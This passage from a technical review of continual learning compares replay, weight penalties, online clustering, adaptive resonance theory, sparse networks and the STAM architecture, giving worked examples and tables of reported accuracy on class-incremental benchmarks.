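In the first two-weight example, the old gradient is zero at the start, so A-GEM does not restrict the first step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move from (1, 0) to (0.9, −0.1). The old gradient is now (−0.1, 0) and the new one is (0.8, 0.8). Their dot product is negative, so the formula changes the new gradient to (0, 0.8), and only the second weight changes from then on. Training ends at (0.9, −0.9), where the prediction for the old input is 0.9. This is much better than the 0.5 from plain training, but A-GEM never corrects the error from the first step. Ordinary replay would correct it, because it keeps lowering the old loss.

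### Class-incremental tests

Van de Ven and Tolias compared the methods on the five pairs of digits, using the same network for each. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the stream. Soft labels are the old classifier's full set of probabilities for a generated image. iCaRL stores and replays images, and assigns a new image to the class whose stored images have average features closest to its own.

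| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | 20.0% |
| SI | 99.1% | 65.4% | 20.0% |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.6% | 71.5% | 23.9% |
| Generative replay | 99.5% | 95.7% | 90.8% |
| Generative replay, soft labels | 99.6% | 96.8% | 91.8% |
| iCaRL, 2,000 stored images | – | – | 94.6% |
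| All data together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

Every method works when the network knows the task, but EWC and SI do no better than a network with no protection when it has to choose among all ten digits. Simple digits are easy to generate, which favours generative replay but doesn't explain why EWC and SI fail.

The gap persists in newer tests. De Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning through Control Minimization*, tuned each method separately and allowed DER++ 200 stored examples. For the photographs, they used a pretrained encoder and kept it frozen, so any forgetting came from the last layers. These are the class-incremental results:

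| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 19.3% | 19.6% | 3.8% |
| EWC | 19.8% | 20.9% | 4.6% |
| SI | 19.7% | 19.8% | 4.7% |
| DER++ | 71.1% | 62.3% | 10.5% |
| All data together | 98.2% | 92.2% | 60.0% |

DER++ performs much better than the weight penalties but much worse than joint training, especially on Tiny ImageNet, where a 200-image buffer has room for only one image per class.

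The result also holds outside image recognition. *Class Incremental Learning for Algorithm Selection* (2025) trained models to predict which of four algorithms would best solve a given problem. Replay with 100 stored examples reached 82.3%, close to the 84% of a model trained on all the data, and GEM was the next best. Weight penalties and distillation did significantly worse.

### Why weight penalties fail at telling old classes from new

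A network can keep every important weight unchanged and still label everything as a new class. In van de Ven and Tolias's experiment, the output units for 8 and 9 are inactive until the last task. The weights leading into them have no effect on earlier predictions, so EWC gives them an importance of zero. Training on 8 and 9 can therefore raise the scores of these two units for every image without increasing the penalty, and the network soon classifies a 0 as an 8. The penalty is based on which weights mattered for telling 0 from 1, and it contains no information about how a 0 differs from an 8 because the network had never compared them.

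Learning without Forgetting has much the same problem, because it never shows the network old images during the new task. Replay shows the network both old and new images, so it can learn the boundary between old and new classes directly.

De Haan and colleagues tested whether a better estimate of importance would help by computing the full Fisher matrix for a small network, but the network still failed in the class-incremental setting. According to their analysis, each new image produces a different push against the old classes. A weight penalty depends only on the current weights, so it applies the same correction for every image and can at best cancel the average push. Their method turns the penalty into a signal inside the network that depends on the current image. It reached 51.4% on the digits without stored examples, but it is much slower because the network must run repeatedly until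 it settles before every update.

This failure is not universal. Heckel's sketched penalty came close to joint training on the same digit stream, using a linear model on fixed random features with squared loss. In that setting, the penalty can reproduce the old loss almost exactly, probably including the part that penalises scoring a 0 highly as an 8. Liu and Chang's corrected EWC reached 29.4% on CIFAR-100 in ten tasks without stored images, compared with 10.6% for ordinary EWC and 23.4% for MAS. When the first task contained half of the classes, it averaged 60.9% over the stream, against 54.2% for iCaRL, which stored 20 images per class. Protecting the old weights seems to help more when a large first task has produced a good encoder.

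### How the methods meet the requirements

| Method | Keeps old examples | Additional storage | Needs task boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, SI, MAS | No | Two numbers per weight | Yes, to record the old weights |
| Learning without Forgetting | No | One copy of the network | Yes, to save the copy |
| Experience replay, DER | Yes | A buffer of fixed size | No |
| Generative replay | No | A generator and copies of both networks | Yes, to save the copies |
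| GEM | Yes | A buffer and one gradient per task | Yes, to sort examples by task |

The table describes the standard version of each method. The original EWC adds a separate penalty for every task, but the version in the table merges these penalties into one.

Weight penalties resist forgetting when the network is told which task it is doing, and they never need old data. However, they store two numbers per weight, which for the digit network take up as much space as about 4,900 images, nearly 25 times the buffer that DER++ used. The comparison reverses for large photographs, because each one takes up far more space. Weight penalties also make it hard for later learning to improve an old skill, because any change from the old weights is penalised. As more weights become important, the network has less freedom to learn new tasks.

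Replay does better on transfer because the network keeps training on old tasks and can improve on them. It can also learn online, training on each new example as it arrives, though it reuses stored examples many times. But it doesn't meet the requirement to work without old data, and replaying as many old images as new ones doubles the computation in each step. Generative replay and Learning without Forgetting don't need old data, but the first depends on good generated images and the second on similar tasks.

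### The case for and against replay

Replay has performed best in class-incremental tests, as the theoretical results on memory suggest. *Forget Forgetting* makes the strongest practical argument for replay, which is that storing data costs far less than computing. Renting a machine with eight high-end graphics processors cost over $30 an hour, while storing a terabyte of data cost less than $25 a month. The paper tested plain replay on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with buffers of different sizes. FOSTER, a more elaborate method that also stores examples, enlarges the network during training.

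| Stored images per class | Replay | FOSTER | Retraining from scratch on the same stored and new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (4%) | 48.6% | 66.2% | 46.2% |
| 200 (40%) | 71.6% | 73.5% | 70.0% |
| 400 (80%) | 75.7% | 77.3% | 78.9% |

With 20 images per class, the usual setting in research, FOSTER was far ahead. With 200 or more, its lead shrank to about two percentage points, and it took four to five times as long to train. Replay was also slightly better than retraining from scratch until the buffer held most of the data. Retraining then overtook it because the continually trained network had lost plasticity. The paper's remedy is to move the less useful weights partway back to their earlier values, then average the weights over the rest of training. This raised accuracy with 200 images per class to 74.5%.

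Privacy rules can forbid keeping the data, however cheap storage is, so methods that store no examples are worth developing even if they score lower.

Large buffers also bring back some of the computation that continual learning is meant to avoid. Suppose there are ten equal tasks, and each epoch covers the new data and the whole buffer. With a buffer of 40% of the old data, training takes 28 units of work, compared with 55 for full retraining and 10 for the new data alone. The work per task still grows with each new task. Van de Ven and colleagues note that learning something usually takes more effort than retaining it, so a learner may need to replay only a small part of its old data. Some researchers suggest replaying only old data that resembles the new data, since unrelated data should interfere less.

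Small devices have little memory for replay, and the small models that run on them may also gain less from it. *Layers Matter* (2026) compared replay with EWC on CIFAR-100, using buffers of 500 to 6,200 images. Replay beat EWC at every buffer size on ResNets, a common type of deep image network, but EWC beat replay at every size on a small network trained from scratch. EWC's accuracies of 45% to 57% suggest that the networks were given the task identity at test time. On a medium-sized network, EWC combined with a 500-image buffer beat replay alone with 6,200 images. A device that is given the task identity may therefore need only a small buffer, but one that has to tell all its classes apart needs some record of each class.

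## Learning by online clustering and sparse local updates

With replay and regularisation, a training step still changes weights throughout the network, and an extra loss term limits or repairs the damage. Other methods let each input alter only a small part of what the learner has stored. The simplest of these is online clustering.

### The nearest centroid moves

An online clustering learner keeps a list of centroids, each of which stands for a group of similar inputs. When an input $x$ arrives, the learner finds the nearest centroid, $c_j$, and moves it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the input:

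$$c_j \leftarrow c_j + \alpha\,(x - c_j)$$

The other centroids do not move. If the nearest centroid is farther from the input than a set threshold, the learner instead creates a new centroid at the input's position. This is known as novelty detection.

Suppose a learner has centroids at (0, 0) and (4, 0), a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a novelty threshold of 1.5. The input (1, 0) is 1 away from the first centroid and 3 away from the second, so the first centroid moves to (0.1, 0). The next input, (4, 3), is 3 away from the nearest centroid. This is more than 1.5, so the learner creates a third centroid at (4, 3).

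Moving $c_j$ towards $x$ is a gradient descent step on half the squared distance between them, but only one centroid appears in this loss. Moving that centroid affects only the inputs near it, whereas a gradient step in an ordinary network changes weights that very different inputs share.

Clustering doesn't assign class labels, so the learner needs some labeled examples before it can classify anything. For example, it can count how often images of each class are assigned to each centroid and predict that centroid's most frequent class. Adding new classes doesn't lower the scores of old ones, unlike in an output layer trained with cross-entropy. The learner also sees each input only once, stores no old examples and doesn't need to know when the task changes.

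### How a centroid forgets

Clustering can still forget. If the input (1, 0) arrives 20 times in a row, the first centroid starts at (0, 0) and moves a tenth of the remaining distance each time. Its first coordinate after $n$ repeats is $1 - 0.9^n$, so after 20 repeats it is at about (0.88, 0). An old input at (−1, 0) was 1 away from this centroid, well within the threshold, but is now 1.88 away, so the learner would treat it as something new.

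The cause is the fixed learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each update reduces the influence of all earlier inputs by 10%, so an input loses more than half its influence after seven updates. The alternative is to keep a count $N$ of the inputs a centroid has absorbed and use a rate of $1/(N+1)$. The centroid is then the exact average of its inputs, whatever order they came in. If the centroid at (0, 0) had already absorbed 100 inputs, 20 repeats of (1, 0) would move it only to (0.17, 0).

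*Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (Barari, Kim and MacLellan, 2025) studies Cobweb/4V, a system that arranges clusters in a tree. Each cluster stores a count, an average and a variance for every pixel. A new image follows one path from the root and updates the clusters along it. The paper compares a version of Cobweb/4V whose tree has a fixed shape with CobwebNN, a neural network with a similar tree that learns by gradient descent at a fixed rate. When one class appeared only in the first two of ten portions of the data, CobwebNN's accuracy on that class fell sharply, while Cobweb/4V's stayed stable.

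The two systems differ in more than their learning rates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But another experiment suggests that updating only a few clusters isn't enough to prevent forgetting. Training CobwebNN along a single path for each image or along all paths at once made no substantial difference in forgetting.

A declining rate also makes the learner adapt very slowly if the world really has changed, because after 1,000 inputs, a new one moves the centroid only about a thousandth of the way toward it. An exact average can be a poor summary too. A hundred inputs at (0, 0) and a hundred at (1, 0) put the centroid at (0.5, 0), where there were no inputs.

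*BayesPCN* (Yoo and Wood, 2022) addresses the same problem in an associative memory, a network that stores images and retrieves them from damaged copies. It keeps an estimate of each weight along with its uncertainty. Each stored image lowers the uncertainty, so later images change the weights less. The network could recall images after storing hundreds more, although the images came from a steady mix rather than a changing stream. To keep the network able to learn, BayesPCN adds a "forget" step that moves the weights partway back to their starting state and raises the uncertainty again. This is a form of graceful forgetting, in which older images fade the most because they have been through more of these steps.

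### Adaptive resonance theory

Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg developed adaptive resonance theory (ART) to explain how brains learn new categories without losing old ones. The theory led to a family of clustering algorithms that, according to *Deep ARTMAP* (2025), are typically immune to catastrophic forgetting.

An ART algorithm first ranks its existing categories by how strongly the input activates them. It then checks whether the top-ranked category matches the input closely enough to pass a threshold called the vigilance, $\rho$. If it does, the category learns from the input. If not, the algorithm suppresses that category and tries the next one, and if none passes, it creates a new category. Higher vigilance produces more categories, each of them narrower.

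This check only controls which inputs a category accepts. Fuzzy ART, a version for continuous inputs, illustrates why the category doesn't drift afterwards. It encodes a number $a$ between 0 and 1 as the pair $(a, 1-a)$, so a category that has seen only 0.8 stores (0.8, 0.2). The input 0.6 becomes (0.6, 0.4). The algorithm takes the smaller number in each position, which gives (0.6, 0.2), and adds them to get a match of 0.8. If the vigilance is 0.7, the input passes. In the simplest form of the learning rule, the category then stores (0.6, 0.2), which stands for the range from 0.6 to 0.8.

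If the input 0.6 now arrives another 20 times, nothing changes, and the category still covers 0.8. The stored numbers can only fall, so the range can widen but never lose values it already covers. The vigilance $\rho$ limits the range's width to $1-\rho$, here 0.3. An input of 0.3 would stretch the range to a width of 0.5, so it starts a new category.

The price is that mistakes are permanent too. A single faulty reading that passes the check widens the category for good.

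### Self-organising maps

A self-organising map (SOM), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982, places its centroids, called units, on a grid. When an input arrives, the nearest unit moves towards it and that unit's neighbours on the grid move towards it by smaller amounts, so neighbouring units come to represent similar inputs. The learning rate and neighbourhood size shrink over time, on a schedule that all units share.

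Such a map can forget even though each unit specialises in one kind of input. In *Neuro-Mimetic Task-Free Unsupervised Online Learning with Continual Self-Organizing Maps*, Vaidya, Mali and colleagues (2024) trained a map on the MNIST digits, one class at a time and in a single pass. By the end, most of its units looked like an 8 or a 9. Images of different digits share a black background, so a new digit is often closer to a unit that has already learned another digit than to an untrained unit. New digits therefore keep overwriting the trained units while others remain unused.

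Their continual SOM (CSOM) gives each unit its own learning rate and neighbourhood size, which shrink each time that unit wins. A unit that has won often is therefore hard to move, while an unused one can still learn quickly. Each unit also keeps a running estimate of how much every pixel varies among its inputs, and the map chooses the winner by a scaled distance:

$$d(x, c) = \sum_i \frac{(x_i - c_i)^2}{\omega_i}$$

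Here $\omega_i$ is the unit's estimated standard deviation for pixel $i$. Suppose a trained unit differs from a new image by 0.5 at some pixel, and an untrained unit by 0.7. By ordinary squared distance, the trained unit wins with 0.25 against 0.49. But if the trained unit has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the untrained one has 0.7, dividing the squared differences by these gives 2.5 and 0.7, and the untrained unit wins. Training therefore narrows the range of images a unit can win, which has much the same effect as a vigilance test.

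The table gives the final accuracy over all ten classes in each dataset. Both maps learned without labels, which were used only afterwards to determine which class each unit represented.

| Dataset | Ordinary SOM | CSOM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 22.9% | 85.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 32.1% | 75.1% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (Japanese characters) | 23.7% | 81.6% |

The CSOM's grids were larger in some of these tests, with 1,225 units compared with 400 on the Japanese characters, so size may explain part of the gap there. On the MNIST digits, the grids were similar in size and the improvement was just as large.

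On CIFAR-10 photographs, the CSOM reached 31.3%, compared with 29.5% for SCALE, an earlier method that learns without labels but stores images. Vaidya and colleagues stress that the CSOM does not need to store images. However, their map for these photographs had 10,000 units, each with an average and a variance for each of 1,024 greyscale pixels. At four bytes per number, the map takes up about 82 MB, more than the 51 MB or so needed to store all 50,000 training images in greyscale.

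### Adding units and freezing them

The most direct way to stop a centroid drifting is to freeze it once it has settled. *Hebbian Continual Representation Learning* (Morawiecki, Krutsylo and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea in a one-layer network called HebbCL. Hebbian learning changes the connection between two units using only information available at that connection, such as how active the two units are. In HebbCL, only the unit that responds most strongly to an input changes, moving its weights towards that input. This is the online clustering rule, except that the unit updated is the most active one rather than the nearest.

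When a unit's weights come close enough to an input, HebbCL freezes the unit permanently and adds a new one, so the network always has a unit left to train. After training, the network represents an image by its units' few strongest responses and sets the rest to zero.

Morawiecki and colleagues removed these steps one by one to see what each contributed. They grouped the representations of MNIST images into ten clusters and measured how well the clusters matched the ten digits.

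| Version of HebbCL | Cluster accuracy | Error when classifying by nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.1% | 6.5% |
| No new units | 29.0% | 8.8% |
| No new units and no freezing | 48.6% | 8.0% |
| All responses kept, not only the strongest | 35.6% | 6.1% |

Freezing without growth did worse than using neither, because the early digits used up the trainable units. But the differences are much smaller on the second measure, which classifies each image by the labels of its ten most similar training images. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the basic Hebbian rule alone had a lower error than the complete method (60.2% against 71.6%). The additional steps seem to make the clusters tidier without always preserving more information.

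Another version, for labelled data, freezes the whole network after each class and adds a new group of units for the next. It reached 93.3% on the class-incremental digits and 40.9% on CIFAR-10, where the weight-penalty methods in the same comparison scored below 18%. Unlike the unlabelled version, it must be told when one class ends and the next begins.

### A few active units instead of one

A frozen unit is useful only for inputs much like the one it has learned. A network can represent more inputs with a fixed number of units if each input activates a small group of them, because each unit can belong to many groups. French's remedy for forgetting used the same idea of limiting the overlap between representations. *Continual Learning with Hebbian Plasticity in Sparse and Predictive Coding Networks* (Safa, 2024) describes this as a soft way of dividing a network among different kinds of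 data.

The fruit fly's sense of smell works this way. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, describe a circuit in which 50 types of input neuron feed about 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from around six randomly chosen inputs, and an inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5%. An odour activates about 100 cells, and two unrelated odours would share only about five.

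Their algorithm, the FlyModel, copies this with a fixed random layer about 40 times as wide as the input. Only the second layer learns. For an input of class $j$, the weight from each active unit to output $j$ grows in proportion to the unit's activity, and every other weight stays the same:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \beta\,\phi_i \quad \text{for the correct class } j \text{ only}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $\beta$ is the learning rate. The rule applies whether or not the prediction was right, and it never lowers a weight to a wrong class.

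Correcting a mistake without reducing any weights can prevent forgetting. Suppose an image of a 3 activates units A, B and C, and the network has learned a weight of 1 from each to the output for 3. An image of a 5 then activates B, C and D. The network answers 3 because B and C have weights to that output. The perceptron, a classic learning rule, would correct the mistake by adding 1 to the weights from B, C and D to the output for 5 and subtracting 1 from their weights to the output for 3. The old image would then score 1 for 3 and 2 for 5, so the network would have forgotten it. The FlyModel makes only the additions, so the old image scores 3 for 3 and 2 for 5, the new image scores 2 for 3 and 3 for 5, and the network classifies both correctly.

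Shen and colleagues tested the FlyModel on 20 classes, ten digits and ten kinds of clothing, which arrived two at a time in a single pass. All methods received the same features from a frozen encoder trained on Japanese characters. The FlyModel's accuracy on each pair of classes fell by an average of 7 percentage points between learning the pair and the end of the stream, compared with 24 points for GEM, 27 for EWC and 42 for a form of generative replay. Its final accuracy was 75%, about 11 points below joint training.

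Replacing the second layer's rule with ordinary gradient training lowered this to 54%. Without the step that silences most of the units, accuracy fell to about 7% with either rule, so the FlyModel depends on both parts. Shen and colleagues also proved that the weights for each class converge to a multiple of the average activity for that class. The FlyModel therefore has a lot in common with RanDumb, the baseline that compares images with class averages over fixed random features.

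### Sparse distributed memory

The FlyModel's first layer is random and is never trained. Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, trained both layers of a similar network by gradient descent. They started from sparse distributed memory, a 1988 model by Pentti Kanerva that stores each pattern in many nearby units and reads it back by adding up their contents.

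Their network, SDMLP, keeps only the $k$ most active units in its hidden layer. It subtracts the activity of the next most active unit from every unit's activity and sets negative results to zero. If four units have activities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and $k$ is 2, the results are 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The gradient is zero for the weights of the silent units, so a gradient step changes only the weights of the two active ones.

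SDMLP also has to scale every unit's weights to the same length and leave out bias terms, which are constants added to a unit's activity. Without either restriction, a few units with large weights or biases were selected for every input, so each new task overwrote them, and accuracy fell from 63% to 20% in a test with 1,000 units. The choice of optimiser mattered almost as much. Adam, a popular one, lowered the accuracy to 23%. It moves weights along a running average of past gradients, so it keeps changing units that are no longer active, and sparse activity then fails to protect old knowledge.

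Some units may never win and so never learn. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues started pretraining on ImageNet with every unit active and gradually reduced the number of active units. They then trained each network on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time, using features from a frozen pretrained encoder as input. Most methods went through each pair of classes 2,000 times, to encourage forgetting, but the FlyModel made a single pass. All the networks had 10,000 hidden units.

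| Method | Class-incremental accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 44% |
| EWC | 65% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 67% |
| SDMLP | 71% |
| FlyModel | 82% |
| SDMLP with EWC | 86% |
| All data together | 93% |

Weight penalties did far better here than the roughly 20% they usually score in class-incremental tests. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to careful tuning, including a change to how EWC and Synaptic Intelligence convert scores into probabilities. Combining SDMLP with EWC works well because SDMLP limits which units change and EWC limits which of their weights do. However, EWC needs a signal when the task changes, and SDMLP alone does not.

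### Choosing the active units by task

In SDMLP and the FlyModel, the input alone determines which units are active, whereas in the Sequential Neural Coding Network from *Lifelong Neural Predictive Coding* (Ororbia, Mali and colleagues, 2022), the task does. Each layer of this network predicts the activity of the layer below, and the network adjusts its activities over 10 to 20 rounds to reduce the prediction errors before changing its weights. The change to a weight is the error at one end of its connection multiplied by the activity at the other, so it needs no error signal from the far end of the network.

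For each task, the network stores a list of numbers per layer that ranks the layer's units. Only the highest-ranked units stay active, so different tasks use largely different units. A separate selector identifies the current task. It signals a new task when label prediction errors jump well above their recent average for five batches in a row. It identifies old tasks by online clustering, comparing a compressed running average of recent inputs with one stored vector per task.

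On the class-incremental digits, the network reached 98.1% in one pass without storing any images. Ororbia and colleagues also tested a longer stream of six tasks, made from halves of the digits, the clothing images and a set of sketches. Average accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 55.0% for the best competitor and 24.1% for ordinary training, though the competitors made 40 passes through each task. The result may depend on the order of the test images, because the selector averages over recent inputs and could perform poorly if images from different tasks were mixed together. Ororbia and colleagues also expect that complex photographs would each need many more rounds of adjustment.

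### Tests of depth

Most of these methods train only one or two layers, and Hebbian rules have been particularly hard to extend to deeper networks. Morawiecki and colleagues noted that adding layers to a Hebbian network often fails to improve its accuracy and can reduce it, and they left this as an open problem.

*Incremental learning for audio classification with Hebbian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trains a deep Hebbian network to recognise sounds. To limit forgetting, it adjusts the learning rate of each kernel, a small filter within a layer, which is a softer version of freezing. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) compares Hebbian training with backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, in sparse networks for sound and video. Hebbian training gave higher accuracy in a deep network on one dataset,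 about the same accuracy on another, and mixed results on the third. According to the paper, this isn't evidence that the rule works at any depth, and the experiments didn't test forgetting. *A Backpropagation-Free Feedback-Hebbian Network for Continual Learning Dynamics* (2026) studies retention, but with only two pairs of associations.

Another approach is to take deep features from a pretrained model. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) applies the fly's random expansion to these features and uses the result to send each input to one of several specialised modules.

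### Order, size and distance

The methods differ in what they need, and the ones with the highest scores on photographs rely on a frozen encoder.

| Method | Input in the tests | Uses labels to learn | Must be told of a task switch | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSOM | Pixels | No | No | Fixed |
| HebbCL without labels | Pixels | No | No | Grows |
| HebbCL with labels | Pixels | Yes | Yes | Grows with each class |
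| Sequential Neural Coding Network | Pixels | Yes | No, detects it | Grows slightly with each task |
| FlyModel | Encoder features | Yes | No | Fixed |
| SDMLP | Encoder features | Yes | No | Fixed |

Results can depend on the order of the inputs. Suppose fuzzy ART with a vigilance of 0.7 receives 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6. It groups 0.2 with 0.4 and starts a new category for 0.6, because adding 0.6 would make the first category's range too wide. In the reverse order, it groups 0.6 with 0.4, and 0.2 gets its own category. Researchers have developed versions of ART that reduce this effect. *Towards Initialization-Agnostic Clustering with Iterative Adaptive Resonance Theory* (2025) cites one that uses two vigilance thresholds. In the CSOM, the classes that arrive first take up more units, leaving fewer for later ones.

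If the number of centroids isn't fixed, it can grow quickly. Dividing each feature into two ranges gives 1,024 combinations for ten features and over a million for twenty. Real data fill only a small part of this space, but the learner will still need new centroids as new kinds of input arrive. If the number of centroids is capped, the learner must eventually merge or delete some, or stop adding more.

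Keeping updates separate also restricts transfer, and Shen and colleagues note that the FlyModel wasn't designed for forward or backward transfer. The trade-off appears in SDMLP, where a smaller $k$ generally reduced forgetting but lowered accuracy on the ImageNet images used for pretraining.

The most serious limitation of these methods is that they all depend on a good measure of similarity. Distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. For random points in a square, the standard deviation of the distance between them is almost half the average distance. With 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, it is only about 2%, so the nearest centroid is hardly nearer than the rest. Images aren't random points, but pixels are still a poor basis for comparing them. Moving a digit a few pixels sideways can change more pixel values than replacing it with a different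 digit.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of features seems to matter more than the choice of clustering rule, though the tests weren't identical. The CSOM and HebbCL, which work on pixels, reached 31% and 41% accuracy. RanDumb reached 56% with fixed random features, and SDMLP and the FlyModel reached 71% and 82% with features from a pretrained encoder.

One solution is to cluster small patches of an image instead of the whole image, as the STAM architecture does. Another is to cluster the features of a trained encoder, but this works best if the encoder stays fixed. When Bricken and colleagues trained an encoder and SDMLP layers together, many units stopped responding and the network failed to learn continually. They think this happened mainly because the features kept changing while the units were adapting to them.

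## STAM: a hierarchy of clustering modules

Self-Taught Associative Memory (STAM) applies online clustering to small image patches of several sizes. Constantine Dovrolis, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed it in 2018 as a model of how the cortex might learn. In 2021, Dovrolis and three co-authors published a working version that kept the clustering but left out several of the original ideas.

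### A module modelled on the cortical column

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle argued that the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, consists of one basic module, the cortical column, repeated many times with small variations. Dovrolis takes this as a premise. Columns in different regions handle sights, sounds and plans, so if they have the same structure, they may also perform the same general computation. Dovrolis suggests that each column clusters its inputs and exchanges predictions with other columns.

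Two observations support clustering. In the inferior temporal cortex, a visual region, some columns respond to faces at any angle and in any light, as though each stored a typical example. Researchers had also shown that a simple circuit of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, modelled on the fly's sense of smell, can do online clustering, and cortical columns contain similar circuits. The exchange of predictions comes from predictive coding, a theory in which higher regions of the cortex predict the activity of lower ones and the lower ones send back the errors.

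Suppose four STAM modules at the lower level each receive one quarter of an image of a 7. Each module finds the centroid nearest to its input and passes it up. A module at the higher level joins the four centroids and clusters the result, so its own centroids stand for whole digits. If the nearest one is a typical 7, the higher module sends each lower module the matching quarter of that 7 as a prediction. Each lower module subtracts the prediction from the centroid it passed up and sends the difference back up as an error.

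Dovrolis expected these predictions to reduce how much the lower modules had to learn. If a stream of animal pictures changes from bright to dark, the higher centroids still fit, because the animals are the same. The predictions from those centroids would then lead the lower modules to darken their existing centroids instead of creating new ones. Each module would also add clusters when it detected novel inputs, and merge two clusters that had moved close together.

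Another reason to stack the modules is that the images become simpler from level to level, according to *A neuro-inspired computing module for unsupervised continual learning*, a set of slides by Dovrolis, Smith and colleagues. If a level has $M$ modules and each replaces its patch with one of $N$ centroids, the level can produce only $N^M$ different images. A level with 100 modules and 10 centroids per module could produce $10^{100}$ images, while a higher level with 25 modules and 100 centroids per module could produce only $10^{50}$, even though each module stores more centroids.

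Dovrolis presents the claims about the cortex as debated. Molnár questions whether columns have the same structure throughout the cortex, and Horton and Adams question whether the structure serves any common function. Dovrolis replies that artificial neural networks are useful even though they rest on a crude model of the neuron, so STAM could be useful even if it is only a caricature of the cortex. That is reasonable, but it means that only experiments, not the neuroscience, can show that STAM learns well, and the 2018 paper contained no experiments.

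### Unsupervised progressive learning

Smith, Taylor and colleagues built STAM to solve a problem they named unsupervised progressive learning (*Unsupervised Progressive Learning and the STAM Architecture*, 2021). The learner receives a changing stream of unlabeled data, sees each example once, and cannot store examples for later training. It may need more features as new kinds of data arrive, and it must keep the features it already has even when the data that produced them stop appearing.

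The learner uses labels only to name what it sees. Smith and Dovrolis (2019), in an earlier paper with the same title, compare this to how animals learn to tell kinds of objects apart before they have names for them, if they ever get names. They also assume that a class's appearance changes slowly, if at all, and set aside abrupt changes, which would require the learner to forget what it knew about the class.

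The closest earlier method was CURL, which also learns from an unlabelled stream without knowing where the boundaries are, but goes over each example several times. Smith and colleagues found that its performance collapsed when it was given each example only once and two or more new classes arrived together. They left it out of their comparison because they thought including it would be unfair.

### The algorithm

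STAM cuts each image into overlapping square patches of three sizes, spaced one pixel apart. A 28-by-28-pixel MNIST image contains 441 patches that are 8 pixels wide, 256 that are 13 wide and 81 that are 20 wide. The patches of one size form a level and share one pool of centroids, so STAM can recognise a stroke anywhere in an image after learning it in one corner.

Each level has a small short-term memory (STM) for new centroids and a long-term memory (LTM) for established ones. STAM processes a patch as follows:

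1. It subtracts the patch's average brightness and divides by the standard deviation, so that similar shapes match under different lighting.
2. It finds the nearest centroid at that level by ordinary (Euclidean) distance.
3. If the distance is above the novelty threshold, it stores the patch as a new centroid in the STM. If the STM is full, it first deletes the centroid that has gone longest without a match.
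4. If the distance is below the threshold and the centroid is in the STM, it moves the centroid a tenth of the way towards the patch.
5. Once an STM centroid has had more than 30 matches, it copies the centroid to the LTM, where it never changes again.

If several patches of an image select the same centroid, only the closest one updates it.

STAM sets its novelty threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances between recent patches and their nearest centroids. Smith and Dovrolis sampled one random patch from each of the last 1,000 images to estimate it. The threshold adapts to the data without tuning, but about one patch in twenty will count as novel even when the stream contains nothing new, or about 22 of the 441 smallest patches in a digit image.

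The STM separates new patches that recur from those that don't. Suppose STAM has seen only 0s and 1s when the first 2 arrives. The corner where the 2's curve meets its base is unlike any stored patch, so STAM creates a centroid for it. Later 2s keep matching this centroid, and it soon reaches the LTM. STAM also creates a centroid for a smudge on one image, but few later patches match it. Once it becomes the least recently used centroid in the STM, STAM deletes it to make room.

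The rule is based only on how often a pattern appears, so it can't distinguish a smudge from a rare but important feature. Smith and colleagues note that STAM would need a longer stream if there were many classes and some were infrequent.

STAM's learning rate is fixed at 0.1 so that it keeps adapting. This lets centroids drift in the STM, but those in the LTM are frozen. The rate still has to be high enough for a centroid to become a useful average before it freezes. After 30 updates at 0.1, the original patch makes up $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, of the centroid. At 0.01, it would make up 74%, and the LTM would contain little more than individual patches. Smith and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that lower rates reduced accuracy, and they give the same explanation.

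The two memories follow the theory of complementary learning systems, in which the brain's hippocampus and cortex work together. The STM corresponds to the hippocampus and the LTM to the cortex.

### What the built version leaves out

| | 2018 proposal | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Input to higher levels | Centroids chosen by the level below | Larger patches of the original image |
| Feedback from higher levels | Predictions | None |
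| Centroids that become similar | Merge | Stay separate |
| Capacity | Fixed | Fixed STM, unlimited LTM |
| How forgetting happens | Unused centroids drift towards new inputs | STAM deletes unused centroids from the STM and never from the LTM |

The slides still included predictions and feedback, but STAM no longer did by September 2019. Smith and Dovrolis also tried a version in which each level rebuilt its input from the centroids of the level below, but left it out because their datasets did not require it. According to the slides, predictions from higher levels could matter most for video and other data that unfold over time.

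Without these connections, the three levels do not affect one another while they learn. STAM clusters the same image separately at each level and combines the results only when it classifies. Its experiments therefore test clustering at several scales with a protected memory, but not whether modules learn better by exchanging predictions.

### Turning centroids into a classifier

Smith and colleagues need a few labelled examples of each class to classify images. They use these only to link existing LTM centroids to classes, without changing the centroids.

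They cut each labelled image into patches and find the nearest centroid for each patch. A patch $x$ adds to the score of its nearest centroid $c$ for the image's class:

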